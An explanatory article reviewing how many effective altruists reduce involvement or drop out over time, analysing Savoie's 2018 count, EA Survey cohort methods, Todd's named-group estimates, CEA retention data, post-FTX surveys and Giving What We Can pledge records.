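# How many effective altruists drop out over time

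## What counts as value drift, and the first count in 2018

Effective altruism (EA) is a research field and a social movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and try to act on what they find. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, the main motive is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Many members give away part of their income, choose a career for its effect on others, or do both. These plans run for decades, so their value depends on how long people stick to them. Someone who plans to spend eight years gaining skills in a well-paid job and then move to a charity will do little good by that plan if they no longer want to move by year six.

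Effective altruists call this problem "value drift". Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) defined it as people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things over time. Savoie posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and also tallied what had become of 38 of his acquaintances. Much of the later work on the subject responds to this post.

### Four changes under one name

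A member may stop donating for several reasons, which can look identical from outside, particularly in a donation record. Her values may have changed, so that she now thinks her own family or country has a stronger claim on her than strangers abroad. She may hold the same values but have lost the motivation to act on them. Her circumstances may have changed, through illness, a lost visa or a move to a city where she knows no other members. Or she may have left the community but still be doing as much good elsewhere.

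Darius Meissner's *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* (2018), published two weeks after Savoie's post, distinguishes value drift, a change in a person's value system or motivation, from lifestyle drift, a change in life circumstances that makes it hard to put unchanged values into practice. Meissner uses both terms only for changes that eliminate most of the good a person could have expected to do in their life. The two can be hard to tell apart. His examples of lifestyle drift include spending heavily on a larger house, a fancier wedding or more travel, and an observer could also take any of those as evidence that the person's priorities had changed.

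Neither of Meissner's terms fits people who leave the community and go on doing good. One commenter under Savoie's post counted seven friends who had left. Two had become less altruistic. The other five were as altruistic as before, but had disliked the social atmosphere or thought the movement ineffective at reaching its own goals. As the commenter said, seven friends of one person can't establish proportions, but they are evidence that some people who leave still care about doing good, so the number who leave shouldn't be treated as the number who stopped caring.

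For this reason some members prefer the term "member dropout". They complain that writers apply "value drift" only to people who become less like effective altruists, not to those who become more altruistic, and that the studies mostly measure ties to a community. Someone who stops donating because she took a pay cut to work at a charity has not drifted in any important sense. Marisa (2019), in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, noted that the broadest definition in use covers any change in values. She thought drift in Savoie's narrow sense was almost certainly harmful, but was a little less sure about the effects of drift in the broad sense.

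In *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (2020), Benjamin Todd of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours defined dropout by behaviour rather than values. He counts people as dropouts when they have stopped both engaging with the EA community and working on paths that the community commonly considers high-impact. He separately tracks decreased involvement, which means doing noticeably less than before without leaving altogether. His definition is much easier to apply than Savoie's or Meissner's. However, it still depends on the community's opinion of which work counts, so a member who quits because she disagrees about what does the most good, and then acts on her own view, may be counted as a dropout.

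### Annual and five-year rates

Some estimates give a loss per year and others a loss over several years. Each year's loss comes out of those who remain, so annual losses compound instead of adding up. If a share *a* of the remaining group leaves every year, the share lost after five years is

1 − (1 − *a*)^5.

At 5% a year, this gives a five-year loss of 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, slightly less than the 25% you would get by adding the annual rates. The retention rate, the share of the starting group still involved, is about 77%. A five-year loss *L* converts to an annual rate of 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/5), so a loss of 10% over five years is about 2% a year, and a loss of 60% is about 17% a year.

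The conversion assumes a constant rate. If people mostly leave early, the annual figure is only an average, and extending it over a whole career will overstate the loss.

### Savoie's count

By April 2018 Savoie had been in the movement for about five years. Thirty-eight of the people he had met in his first year satisfied his three criteria. First, they would have called themselves effective altruists for at least six months. Second, they had taken a concrete step, such as working for an EA organisation, running a local group or taking the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Third, he had kept in touch with them well enough to know what had happened to them, even if they had left. Savoie had worked for four EA organisations and lived in four countries over the period, so the 38 did not all come from one office or city.

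He divided them into "50% donors" and "10% donors", which he meant as rough proxies for how important EA was in a person's life. The 50% group included people who worked long hours for an EA organisation and made most of their decisions with EA as the first priority, however much they donated. The 10% group included people who ran a local chapter but put other things first. He did not count switching from one cause to another as drift. He did not count small changes either, and wrote that he could not have noticed a fall from 50% to 40%.

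After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group were still at about 50%, and 8 of the 22 people in the 10% group were still at about 10%. Nobody had moved up from 10% to 50%.

| Group | People | Stayed at their level | Drifted | 95% interval for the share who drifted | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 9 | 7 (44%) | 23–67% | 11% |
| 10% | 22 | 8 | 14 (64%) | 43–80% | 18% |
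| Both | 38 | 17 | 21 (55%) | 40–70% | 15% |

Savoie fairly summed this up as roughly half the population drifting over five years. He also wrote that the more dedicated people drifted noticeably less, "~30% vs ~60%", but his own counts give 44% for the more dedicated group (seven out of 16). He did not explain the 30%. It may be a slip, or it may reflect a different tally, since five out of 16 would give 31%. Within a month, another commenter was quoting the line as agreeing with a separate count.

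With the correct figures the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, and the samples are too small to make much of it. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions in small samples. For an observed share *p* among *n* people, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For the 50% group, *p* is 0.4375 and *n* is 16, which gives 0.45 ± 0.22, or roughly 23% to 67%. For the 10% group, *p* is 0.636 and *n* is 22, which gives 0.62 ± 0.19, or roughly 43% to 80%. The two ranges overlap from 43% to 67%.

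Overlapping confidence intervals do not prove that two groups are alike. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this inference as a common error. It is better to compare the groups directly. Fisher's exact test on the four counts gives a p-value of about 0.32, meaning that if dedication made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three. More dedicated people may well drift less, but these 38 people are weak evidence for it. The intervals also overstate the precision of the data, because they assume that the cases are independent draws from a wider population, and people who share a friend, and often an employer or a city, are not independent.

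### Drifting and leaving

Two commenters asked Savoie how many of the seven drifters in the 50% group had left entirely and how many had only slipped to the 10% level. He said he had not broken the data down that way, but "a quick look" suggested about 75% had moved from 50% to 10%. He must have meant 75% of the drifters, since more than half the group had not moved. Three quarters of seven is about five, which leaves two of the original 16, or 12.5%, who left entirely.

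This considerably changes what the headline figure means. Pablo Stafforini found the reply almost two years later and wrote that he had assumed until then that all seven had left the community. Todd also first presents 44% and 64% as dropout rates, then uses the reply to lower the rate for the 50% group to 2 in 16, with another 31% showing decreased involvement. A rate based on two people is very uncertain, and the Wilson interval for 2 out of 16 runs from about 3% to 36%.

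There is no such breakdown for the 10% group. Fourteen people fell noticeably below that level, but some of them may have kept giving a few per cent or attending events. So the number of the 38 who left completely could be as low as two (5%) or as high as 16 (42%). The claim that "half of effective altruists leave within five years" goes well beyond this count.

### How far to trust the sample

Savoie called his group a convenience sample and wished for something more rigorous. He chose the people, placed them in their groups and judged where they had ended up, and nobody else checked his judgments. Both levels came from memory. Nobody had written down in 2013 how dedicated each person was, which is easy to misremember after learning how things turned out.

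Savoie argued that most of the errors in his count lead it to understate drift. He tended to befriend more dedicated people and to lose touch with those who left, and he could count only people whose later lives he knew about. This survivorship bias, in which people who left are missing from the data, could be large. If ten more people had met his other criteria, fallen out of contact and left, the overall figure would rise from 55% to 65%. The estimate of full departures is even more vulnerable to this bias, because people who left completely are the most likely to have lost contact with him. Adding three such people to the 50% group would raise its figure from 2 in 16 to 5 in 19, or 26%. Savoie added that the movement had faced no major controversy in those years, and that its members were mostly young and had not started families.

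Other factors could make his figures overstate drift. People in the 50% group had plenty of room to fall on his scale and almost none to rise. If he met some of the 38 in an unusually enthusiastic year, their later return to normal would count as drift. Todd also suspects that losses were higher among people who joined in 2013 or earlier, when nobody had settled what effective altruism was, and his review of other groups gives lower estimates for highly engaged members.

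A few long-standing members told Savoie that the numbers matched their intuitions, which reassured him somewhat. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they were observing the same small community and had the same trouble noticing who had left. The count makes it hard to believe that drift is rare among people like his acquaintances, but it can't establish a rate for members in general.

### Objections in the comments

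The sharpest challenge to the word "drift" came from a commenter who had recently had a baby. She wrote that Savoie's data fitted both people whose values had weakened and people who cared as much as ever but found their values harder to act on, and that the community should treat these two groups very differently. Savoie agreed that the groups differ. He said he generally wouldn't count someone as drifted if something such as carpal tunnel syndrome had clearly reduced their capacity, as long as they were otherwise working on the projects they would have wanted to. He suggested separating "value change" from "action change", and said he had used "value drift" for both because he expected changed values to lead to changed actions in time. The commenter thought that people usually change what they do first and their values follow. If she is right, a supportive environment matters more than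 holding people to their past opinions.

She also said that since the birth, other members had constantly assumed that she no longer cared about having a large impact and might want to stay at home, which she found insulting and hurtful. Nobody asked the child's father, also a member, about any of this. News of opportunities often travels informally in the community, so people who are presumed to have lost interest hear of fewer of them, which can make the presumption come true. Savoie replied that it is clearly wrong to assume a parent of either sex will definitely drift. In his view, a couple who had planned on children and changed their lives in the expected ways had not drifted. But in his post he listed having children among the life changes behind the drift he had seen, and he did not say how many of the 21 drifters were parents or how he had applied this rule to them.

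Gregory Lewis's *Comment on 'Empirical data on value drift'* (2018) accepted the numbers as roughly in line with his own, slightly more optimistic, impressions. But he objected to Savoie's post comparing drift to unwanted weight gain, which presents it as a kind of decay to guard against. Lewis imagined a person who goes from 50% to around 10% after marrying and starting a family. That person would probably say that EA still matters, but that their spouse and children now matter more. They might not regret the change, and their younger self might not have been disappointed to learn of it. In that case it is hard to say what has gone wrong, or why the younger self should try to prevent it.

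Another commenter replied that in a common intermediate case, the younger self would be dismayed by the change, while the older self is content and calls it wisdom. Neither self has an obvious right to overrule the other. The commenter also saw no safe default, because taking no precautions means accepting whatever drift may occur.

Another exchange shows how much a judgment of drift depends on the standard used. One member wrote that he gave about 15% of his income, or some $30,000 a year, and spent 20 hours a week on EA projects. In college he had expected that by then he would be giving about $100,000 a year or working on such projects full-time. He was unsure how bad this drift was. Another commenter told him that what he expected as a student had perhaps never been likely. He had fallen well short of his earlier plans, but he would not count as a dropout under Todd's definition.

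Several readers wanted a comparison with other movements, and one thought that keeping half of a group for five years might be rather good. Savoie said that about 80% of vegetarians eventually give up the diet. That is a lifetime figure for a diet, so it is hard to compare with five years of involvement in a movement. Others asked for a proper study that would follow the same people over time, and one commenter replied that the 2018 EA Survey, a questionnaire open to the whole community, might address the question.

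## Estimates from surveys and from following named groups

The 2018 survey provided an estimate that covered far more people than Savoie could have known. Peter Wildeford (2019), then publishing as Peter Hurford, worked it out with David Moss in *EA Survey 2018*. Both were researchers at Rethink Priorities, which analyses the survey. Nobody keeps a list of the movement's members, so they had to infer who had left from who had stopped answering the survey. They tried two methods, which gave very different results.

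### Matching email addresses

Respondents can leave an email address, which the survey team encrypts and uses to link one person's answers across years. Of the people who gave an address in 2017, 27% gave the same address again in 2018. Of those who identified as effective altruists and gave an address in 2015, 16% reappeared in 2017 and 15% in 2018.

The movement is very unlikely to be losing almost three quarters of its members every year, as the 27% would imply if read literally. If only 27% stayed each year, the 2015 group would have shrunk to 7% after two years and 2% after three, but it stood at 16% and then 15%. Most of the missing people seem to have disappeared at once, as you would expect if they had changed address, left the box empty or skipped a survey. Wildeford also thought this method was the less accurate of the two. In his conclusion, he reports its result as about 16% retention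 "after 4-5 years", but the surveys he matched were only two or three years apart.

### Comparing cohorts

The second method compares the number of 2018 respondents who say they joined in 2014 or earlier with the number who took the survey in 2014, all of whom must have joined by then. This doesn't require identifying anyone. The numbers were 885 and about 1,500, a ratio of 59%, which Wildeford rounded to 60% retention. A loss of 40% over four years is equivalent to 12% a year, or 47% over five years.

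The trouble is that the two numbers depend on how many members took each survey. Suppose that *N* people were involved in 2014 and a share *a* of them answered that year. By 2018 a share *R* of the *N* were still involved, and a share *b* of those answered. The ratio is then

(*N* × *R* × *b*) / (*N* × *a*) = *R* × *b*/*a*.

This equals the true retention rate *R* only if the two response rates are the same. If the response rate was 30% in 2014, retention was 89% with a 20% response rate in 2018, 59% with 30%, and 44% with 40%. Nobody knows *N*, so both response rates are unknown. One commenter on the post estimated that the 2018 survey reached 25–30% of Giving What We Can's members, but those members may not be typical, and there is no matching figure for 2014.

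Wildeford at first thought the method would overstate retention, because early members who missed the 2014 survey could answer the 2018 one and offset people who had left. A commenter asked why this should outweigh the opposite case, in which early members answered in 2014 and skipped 2018. The commenter expected 60% to be slightly too low, because people probably get tired of filling in the same survey. Wildeford conceded the point, but said the opposing errors still made the true rate hard to estimate. Asked to choose, he guessed that it was close to 60%. Another error more clearly inflates the retention estimate, because anyone who joined in 2014 after that year's survey closed could be among the 885 but not among the 1,500.

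The survey also includes people with very different levels of commitment. In 2019, only about half of respondents rated their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an average across all respondents is a poor guide to how long the most committed members stay.

### Todd's named groups

For his August 2020 review, Todd looked for groups of more engaged people whom he and his colleagues could check one by one. He expected people to stay involved mainly because of their friends and colleagues in the movement. Checking by name also avoids the survey's main weakness, because others may know where a person works even if that person never answers a questionnaire.

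Todd's oldest group is the 17 staff and volunteers who made up the 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. In 2018 an anonymous commenter under Savoie's post estimated that perhaps four of them had dropped out. In 2020 Todd counted three dropouts, plus two people who had become less involved. He thought one person had probably left within the past two or three years, which implies that only about two had dropped out when the commenter estimated four. Either somebody had come back or two well-informed people judged the same colleagues differently. In a group of 17, classifying one person differently changes the dropout rate by six percentage points.

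The 69 people who attended a weekend retreat that CEA held in 2014 are a better sample. They ranged from founders of the movement to people who had only recently heard of it. Todd and his colleagues counted someone as still involved if they were doing something at least as demanding as keeping a Giving What We Can pledge. Six years later, about 10 people, or 14%, no longer met this standard. The 14% excludes others who had cut back but still met it, for instance by giving up a planned career in EA and only keeping the pledge.

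Unlike Savoie's count, the list also records early engagement, because it identifies staff and speakers. None of the 14 staff had clearly dropped out, though two had become less involved. Of the 24 speakers, one had dropped out and 20 were working at EA organisations.

Todd put the loss among everyone except the speakers at 20%, or nine people out of 45. But those 45 include most of the staff, none of whom had left. Without them, nine of the remaining 31 or so had left, close to 30%, compared with one of about 38 staff and speakers. If the two lists did not overlap (Todd says they mostly don't), Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004. This supports the idea that committed people leave less often much more strongly than Savoie's count does.

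The last group, drawn from 80,000 Hours' records, was about 27 people whose changes of career plan the organisation had given its highest ratings. None had dropped out, but on average only about two years had passed, and Todd noted that people may be unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs.

| Group | People | Dropped out | Years | 95% range | Equivalent five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
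| CEA team, 2011 | 17 | 3 (18%) | 9 | 6–41% | 10% |
| Retreat, 2014: everyone | 69 | about 10 (14%) | 6 | 8–25% | 12% |
| Retreat: speakers | 24 | 1 (4%) | 6 | 1–20% | 4% |
| Retreat: staff | 14 | 0 | 6 | up to 19% | 0% |
| 80,000 Hours' top plan changes | about 27 | 0 | 2 | up to 10% | 0% |

The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If each person has a probability *p* of leaving over the period, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* leaves is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no losses:

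*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The upper bound on dropout is 19% over six years for the 14 staff, and a little over 10% over two years for the 27 people with top plan changes. The second figure compounds to 24% over five years, so a group that will lose nearly a quarter of its members in five years could still have lost none after two.

### Todd's overall estimates

From these groups, Savoie's count, the survey and the pledge data, Todd arrived at four estimates for a five-year period:

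- 10% for people who are highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated, of whom he thought there were about 500
- 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, roughly the level of someone working at an EA organisation
- 30% for people who rate their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5 but don't necessarily have close social ties to the movement
- 40% for Giving What We Can members who are not very involved otherwise.

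These are rates of decreased involvement, although later writers often quote them as dropout rates. They are partly based on judgment, and Todd called them "not especially robust". He gave the most weight to the retreat's speakers, and wrote that about 7% of them had left or become less involved. That figure doesn't match the counts in his post, since one speaker out of 24 is 4% and two are 8%.

He then extended the estimates to a whole career. He expected the risk to fall with time, so for the most engaged core he supposed losses of 10% in the first five years, 7% of the remainder in the next five, and 15% of those still left between years 10 and 30. The share who stay throughout is

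0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 = 0.71,

which he reported as about 70%. Todd at first gave a shorter expected length of involvement, but a commenter pointed out that this implied a career of only about 24 years. With a 40-year career, and with each leaver placed at the middle of the period in which they leave, the average comes to about 32 years. Todd changed his figure to roughly 30. He had previously assumed that a typical member would stay for less than half of their career, so the new figure moved much of their expected impact to work they would do 15 or more years later.

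This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk of leaving falls over time. If 10% left in every five-year period, only 53% would remain after 30 years, and if 20% left, only 26% would. There is some reason to expect the risk to fall: Todd had the impression that the losses in his groups came early, and the people most likely to leave any group tend to go first. But he had no data beyond ten years and, because most members were under 35, little on the effect of starting a family.

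### Pooling the samples

One reader combined the groups of known size in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows each group its own underlying rate, and estimated a mean five-year dropout rate of about 23%, with a 90% interval of 5–41%. Todd objected that the groups differed too much in engagement to combine usefully, and suggested analysing highly engaged and broader groups separately. The reader replied that random-effects models are designed for such differences, but agreed that 23% was not the "true" rate of anything. When the reader added engagement to the model, expected dropout for highly engaged groups was 21 percentage points lower in one version and 31 points lower in another (7% against 38%).

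The model can handle groups with different dropout rates, but its average depends on which groups happened to have records. Adding two more staff lists to the pool would have lowered the average without changing anyone's chance of leaving. Comparing engaged groups with broader ones is more useful, although the size of the difference clearly varies with the modelling choices.

### CEA's records

By 2021, one of CEA's goals was to keep highly engaged people engaged. In *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, Ben West (2021) checked how many people who had used CEA's services in 2020 appeared again by early July 2021. He mostly matched email addresses, but CEA had by then unified many of its logins, and he could look for each person in data from events, the Forum, the EA Survey, donations and online courses. He found 56% of the 1,091 people who had attended a virtual conference in 2020 again,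 and 68% of the 2,347 who had read the Forum while logged in. Among the 129 conference attendees who said they worked for an EA organisation, he found 70%.

West then looked up the other 39 of those 129 by hand. Sixteen still had the same job, five had moved to another job that he considered EA work, and he knew personally that eight others were still involved. Six seemed to have left, three had never really been employees, and he could find nothing about one. So at least 29 of the 39 people missing from the automatic match were still involved. Email matching can therefore badly understate retention, even with good records and over a short period.

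Six losses out of 129 is 4.7%, or 95.3% retention over roughly a year. West noted that this was almost identical to the 95.6% a year implied by Todd's estimate of 20% dropout over five years. The agreement is partly luck, because the 95% interval for 6 out of 129 runs from about 2% to 10% a year, or about 10% to 40% over five years. The two figures also define dropout differently, since Todd's includes people who only cut back, while West's would count someone who had quit an EA job but read one Forum post in 2021 as retained.

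West calculated that CEA would need a sample of 185 people to detect a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90%, which would double the loss rate. He had only 129 people, many of whom had to be looked up by hand. CEA therefore began to consider tracking the users of its services instead, since there are many more of them.

The word "engaged" is ambiguous here too. In the comments on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, another analysis of this kind, a reader pointed out that more than half of EA Survey respondents meet CEA's definition of an engaged member, while only about 10% work at EA organisations. A retention rate for one of these populations can't be applied to the other. The same reader wrote that Wildeford's cohort estimate could be improved "quite a bit" with the extra years of survey data, but in 2024 a member of the survey team said they had failed to get funding for more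 analysis of the community's growth.

### Comparisons with other movements

Comparisons with other groups can help show whether a loss of 20% or 40% over five years is high. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spent a day looking for comparable figures from churches, activists and vegetarians. He concluded that the movement was probably slightly better than average at keeping its highly engaged members, though with wide uncertainty.

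For churches, West used a survey of people who had attended youth ministries at Southern Baptist megachurches as teenagers. Of those who had been the most engaged, 42% no longer reported high involvement. They had left at different times, so West calculated the constant annual rate that would produce this total and got 14.5%, or 54% over five years. A commenter objected that people who had slipped from high to moderate involvement had not dropped out, and that only 8% had fallen below moderate. The same calculation with 8% gives about 2% a year, or 10% over five years. The five-year figure for churches is therefore above or below Todd's 20%, depending on how dropping out is defined. West replied that the researcher had recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so the 8% left out most people who had really left.

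The activists had applied to join Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project whose volunteers, mostly students, faced severe violence. About 20 years later, 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, but only 11% were very involved in the antinuclear movement. West's five-year loss rates for applicants range from 15% to 51%, largely because they too depend on what counts as still being active.

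The vegetarian figure contains an error. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, had estimated that the average vegetarian keeps to the diet for 3.9 to 7.2 years. If the chance of quitting is the same every year, it is one divided by the average duration, or 14–26%. West entered these annual rates in his table as five-year rates. The correct five-year figures are

1 − (1 − 1/7.2)^5 = 53% and 1 − (1 − 1/3.9)^5 = 77%.

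A commenter spotted the problem within two days, and West corrected the body of his post. But the summary table still has 14–26%, and the text still includes his earlier conclusion that EA's retention is similar to vegetarianism's or slightly worse. With the corrected figures, vegetarians quit more often than any of Todd's four groups. The constant rate is also doubtful. Another commenter noted that the average combines many short attempts with a minority that last decades, in which case even more people may have quit by year five.

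### After the collapse of FTX

Todd's estimates assumed that the movement would continue in something like its current form, and he left readers to judge the risk of a collapse. He also warned that past dropout rates might be a poor guide to future ones, because the movement had not yet been through a major public scandal. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, one of the movement's best-known donors, was later convicted of fraud.

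Surveys since then have recorded a fall in morale but not how many people left. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss 2023) found average satisfaction with the community of 6.95 out of 10 among people who answered after the collapse, compared with 7.26 in 2020. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers 2024) reported an average of 6.77 in a follow-up survey of 398 people a year later. In that survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year, 29% said they had become more engaged and 31% reported no change. The survey also found that 5.5% no longer attended EA events, 4.3% had stopped working on any EA projects and 2.5% had stopped donating to them.

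These answers probably understate the damage. Moss and colleagues recruited through the Forum and an email to earlier survey-takers, and as they noted, people who had greatly reduced their involvement were much less likely to reply. Respondents also compared their engagement with a year earlier, around December 2022, so the question missed anyone who had already cut back in the first weeks after the collapse. There is also no figure for an ordinary year for comparison, when some members would become less engaged as they changed jobs or had children.

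The share of people who expect to stay involved barely changed between 2022 and 2024. In the 2022 survey, 84.1% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and 5.1% thought it unlikely. In 2024 the figures were 85.9% and 4.7%. But only people who are still involved answer the question, so the results could well have been the same even if a third of the members had left in between. Sleegers and Moss note this themselves and suggest treating the figure as an early warning of trouble.

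The most recent numbers are for growth. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. The group CEA describes as committing to impact, mainly people who attend its EA Global conferences, grew from about 3,900 to 4,900. These totals can't be converted into a retention rate, because CEA counts everyone who qualifies in a given year, whether or not they qualified the year before. A net gain of 1,000 could mean that 500 people left and 1,500 arrived, or that 2,000 left and 3,000 arrived. Much of the growth came from new or larger events, while the number of people who logged in to the Forum rose by only 1%.

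## Whether people keep the Giving What We Can pledge

Members of Giving What We Can take the 10% Pledge, which normally runs until they retire. The organisation knows exactly who has joined, so there is no difficulty in deciding who counts as a member. Its records are much less informative about who has donated, because it encourages members to log their donations on its website, which it calls recording, but the pledge doesn't require this.

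### The first figures

Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* covered the 386 members who had joined before 2014. Of these, 173 (45%) had recorded enough donations to meet the pledge or had told staff that they had met it. The review's upper estimate was 80%, based on the 200 members who had recorded both their income and their donations, of whom 161 had kept the pledge. The true share could have been as high as 90%, since only 39 of the 386 members had recorded both figures and fallen short.

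A much lower estimate of losses also circulated. Wildeford (2019) reports in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that the organisation's analysis of data up to 2014 found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% "went silent", meaning they had not replied for two years. He gives the total as 5.8%, but the two rates add up to 6.4%, or 6.3% if they compound, and he later puts attrition at about 4.8% in the same post. The 1.7% may be an average over the organisation's whole history. The *Giving Review* lists 15 known departures by the end of 2014, or about 1.6% per year of membership since 2009. But 14 of the 15 left in 2014, which is 3.6% of the 386 members. The two-year rule also delayed the count of silent members, because recent joiners could not yet qualify.

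At about this time a Forum user asked the organisation to publish results by cohort, showing how many of each year's joiners had given 10%, were students, had fallen short or had not replied. In 2013 Giving What We Can had replaced its signed paper form with online sign-up. The user compared this to a bank that keeps growing by lending to less reliable borrowers, whose total lending looks healthy for years before the losses appear. Staff replied that they had no reason to think the new members less serious, and that they now made more effort to get to know them. The *Giving Review* then published some cohort data, including the share of each cohort that recorded any donation:

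| Year joined | Members | Recorded in 2012 | Recorded in 2013 | Recorded in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 32 | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 2010 | 34 | 59% | 68% | 50% |
| 2011 | 100 | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| 2012 | 102 | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| 2013 | 118 | – | 46% | 61% |

These cohorts show no steady decline, but most of their members had joined before online sign-up could have made much difference. Later data fitted the user's worry better. Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, charted the organisation's figures up to 2022 and found that cohorts from about 2015 onwards stopped recording faster than earlier ones. (His wife had once been the organisation's president, which he disclosed.)

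### Checking the pledge against the EA Survey

Wildeford used the EA Survey to check whether members kept the pledge. The survey asks people about their income and donations, and whether they have taken the pledge. He excluded students, who only have to give 1% of their spending money, and people who earned $10,000 or less. Of the remaining members, 62% had given at least 10% of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017. If 5.8% of members lapsed each year, 74% of a group would remain after five years, so either members were lapsing much faster than the organisation thought or the survey was missing some of their donations.

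Members who gave less than 10% of their income gave 4.5% on average, compared with 2.4% among non-members who also gave less than 10%. About 22% of members gave 5% or less.

Some American donors put two years of donations into one year to reduce their tax, so they appear to break the pledge every other year. To account for this, Wildeford averaged donations for 2015 and 2016, which the 2017 survey had asked about, and found that 69% of members reached 10%. He found no large group giving around 20% in 2017, which suggests that few people were bunching their donations in ways the average had missed.

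A commenter called AGB pointed out a similar problem that would leave no such group. The British tax year runs from April to April and the Australian one from July to June. A member who gives exactly 10% in each tax year may give 13% in one calendar year, 8% in the next and 11% in the one after, and so seem to break the pledge about half the time. Many respondents had given 8–10%. AGB therefore trusted the two-year figure of 69% most, although some of the people counted may not yet have been members in 2015. AGB's best guess was that 73% of the members in the survey were keeping the pledge, with a 90% interval of 45–88%.

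Wildeford also checked whether people had wrongly described themselves as members. He had names and enough information for 190 people who said they had joined before 2017, and 69% of them had kept the pledge. The organisation's roster listed 48 of the 59 who had not kept it (81%) and 46 of a random 50 who had (92%). Removing the apparent non-members from both groups raises the share who kept the pledge only from 69% to about 72%. The 69% is well above the 52% for the main sample, possibly because people who keep the pledge are more willing to give their names.

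Income was the best predictor of compliance that Wildeford tested. People one income bracket higher were about 11 percentage points more likely to keep the pledge, though the correlation with exact income was only 0.15. People who had been members for longer also seemed more likely to comply, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the dozen or so tests he ran, and it could also be due to survivorship bias.

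The same bias affects every figure in his post. One commenter expected the true share keeping the pledge to be "much lower" after counting people who had drifted away, and suggested picking 25 members at random and persistently contacting them with handwritten letters and phone calls. A sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, but it would have included people who had stopped filling in community surveys, whom a larger voluntary survey would still miss.

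### From steady giving to falling giving

In its evaluation of 2020–2022, Giving What We Can concluded that the average pledger's recorded donations stayed level or rose slightly over time, even though it counted everyone who recorded nothing as giving nothing. Its staff had expected a fall. Some people stopped recording donations, but those who continued gave enough extra to make up for it. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) concluded instead that the average pledger's recorded donations fell over time.

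Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at the organisation, used newer data and a different method, analysing the share of pledgers who record any donations separately from the average amount they record. The average had risen noticeably in the 2009–2012 cohorts but barely moved in the 2020–2023 cohorts. He judged the early cohorts unrepresentative and left them out of the trend. Without their growing donations, nothing offset the people who stopped recording, and the estimate of lifetime recorded donations per pledger fell from about $136,000 to $88,000, both in 2024 dollars. Whitfield stressed that he was correcting the model and did not think newer pledges had become less valuable.

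His formula for the share of pledgers who record a donation *t* years after joining is

P(*t*) = *c* + (*y*₀ − *c*)(1 − *r*)^*t*.

Here *y*₀ is the share who record donations in their first year, 59.4%. The share eventually settles at a floor *c* of 27.8%. The gap between the share and this floor shrinks at an annual rate *r* of 48%.

| Years since pledging | Calculation | Share recording |
|---|---|---|
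| 0 | 27.8% + 31.6% | 59% |
| 1 | 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52 | 44% |
| 2 | 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52² | 36% |
| 5 | 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52⁵ | 29% |

So about half of those who record donations at first have stopped after five years, a bigger loss than the 40% Todd had guessed for otherwise uninvolved members. Ordinary charities lose donors faster. The NonProfit Times' *Data Shows 9-Point Spread In Best Donor Retention Practices* reports that 56% of donors across the sector give again the next year, and 65% at the best organisations. In Whitfield's model, the share recording donations falls by a quarter in the first year and by less than a fifth in the second. This comparison makes the pledge look a little better than it is, because his figures allow for people who skip a year and come back, and because 41% of pledgers record nothing in their first year.

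Whitfield assumed that pledgers join at 30 and give until 65. Adding up P(*t*) over those 35 years gives the number of years in which an average pledger records donations:

35 × 0.278 + 0.316/0.48 = 9.73 + 0.66 = 10.39.

At $8,491 a year, this comes to about $88,200. The 28% floor accounts for 9.73 of the 10.39 years, or 94% of the money. The total therefore depends almost entirely on that share of pledgers continuing to record donations for 35 years, and the steep early losses hardly affect it. Whitfield had only ten years of data. He acknowledged that the share might fall again later, but thought the remaining pledgers might also give more as they got older, and assumed the two effects would roughly cancel out.

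Kaufman's charts give some reason to doubt the floor. He found that the loss of recording members slows down after the first few years but doesn't stop, and put it at around 2–6% a year. Suppose that Whitfield's floor shrinks by 4% a year. The 35 years then count as only

(1 − 0.96^35)/0.04 = 19.0,

and the total falls to (0.278 × 19.0 + 0.66) × $8,491, or about $50,000. A rate of 2% gives about $65,000 and a rate of 6% about $40,000. A decline from the very start is probably too pessimistic, because the older cohorts in Whitfield's data did seem to level off at 25–30%. If the floor holds for ten years and then shrinks by 4% a year, the total is again about $65,000. None of these cases allows for rising donations.

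### Giving without recording

All of these figures are for recorded donations. Five readers commented on Kaufman's post that they had not recorded their giving properly. One had kept the pledge for ten years and recorded almost nothing. Another said that recording didn't feel like a core part of the pledge. A third gave mostly to unusual one-off projects, though not always enough to reach 10%. These comments show that some giving goes unrecorded, but not how common this is, because people who comment on posts about pledge statistics are among the most committed members.

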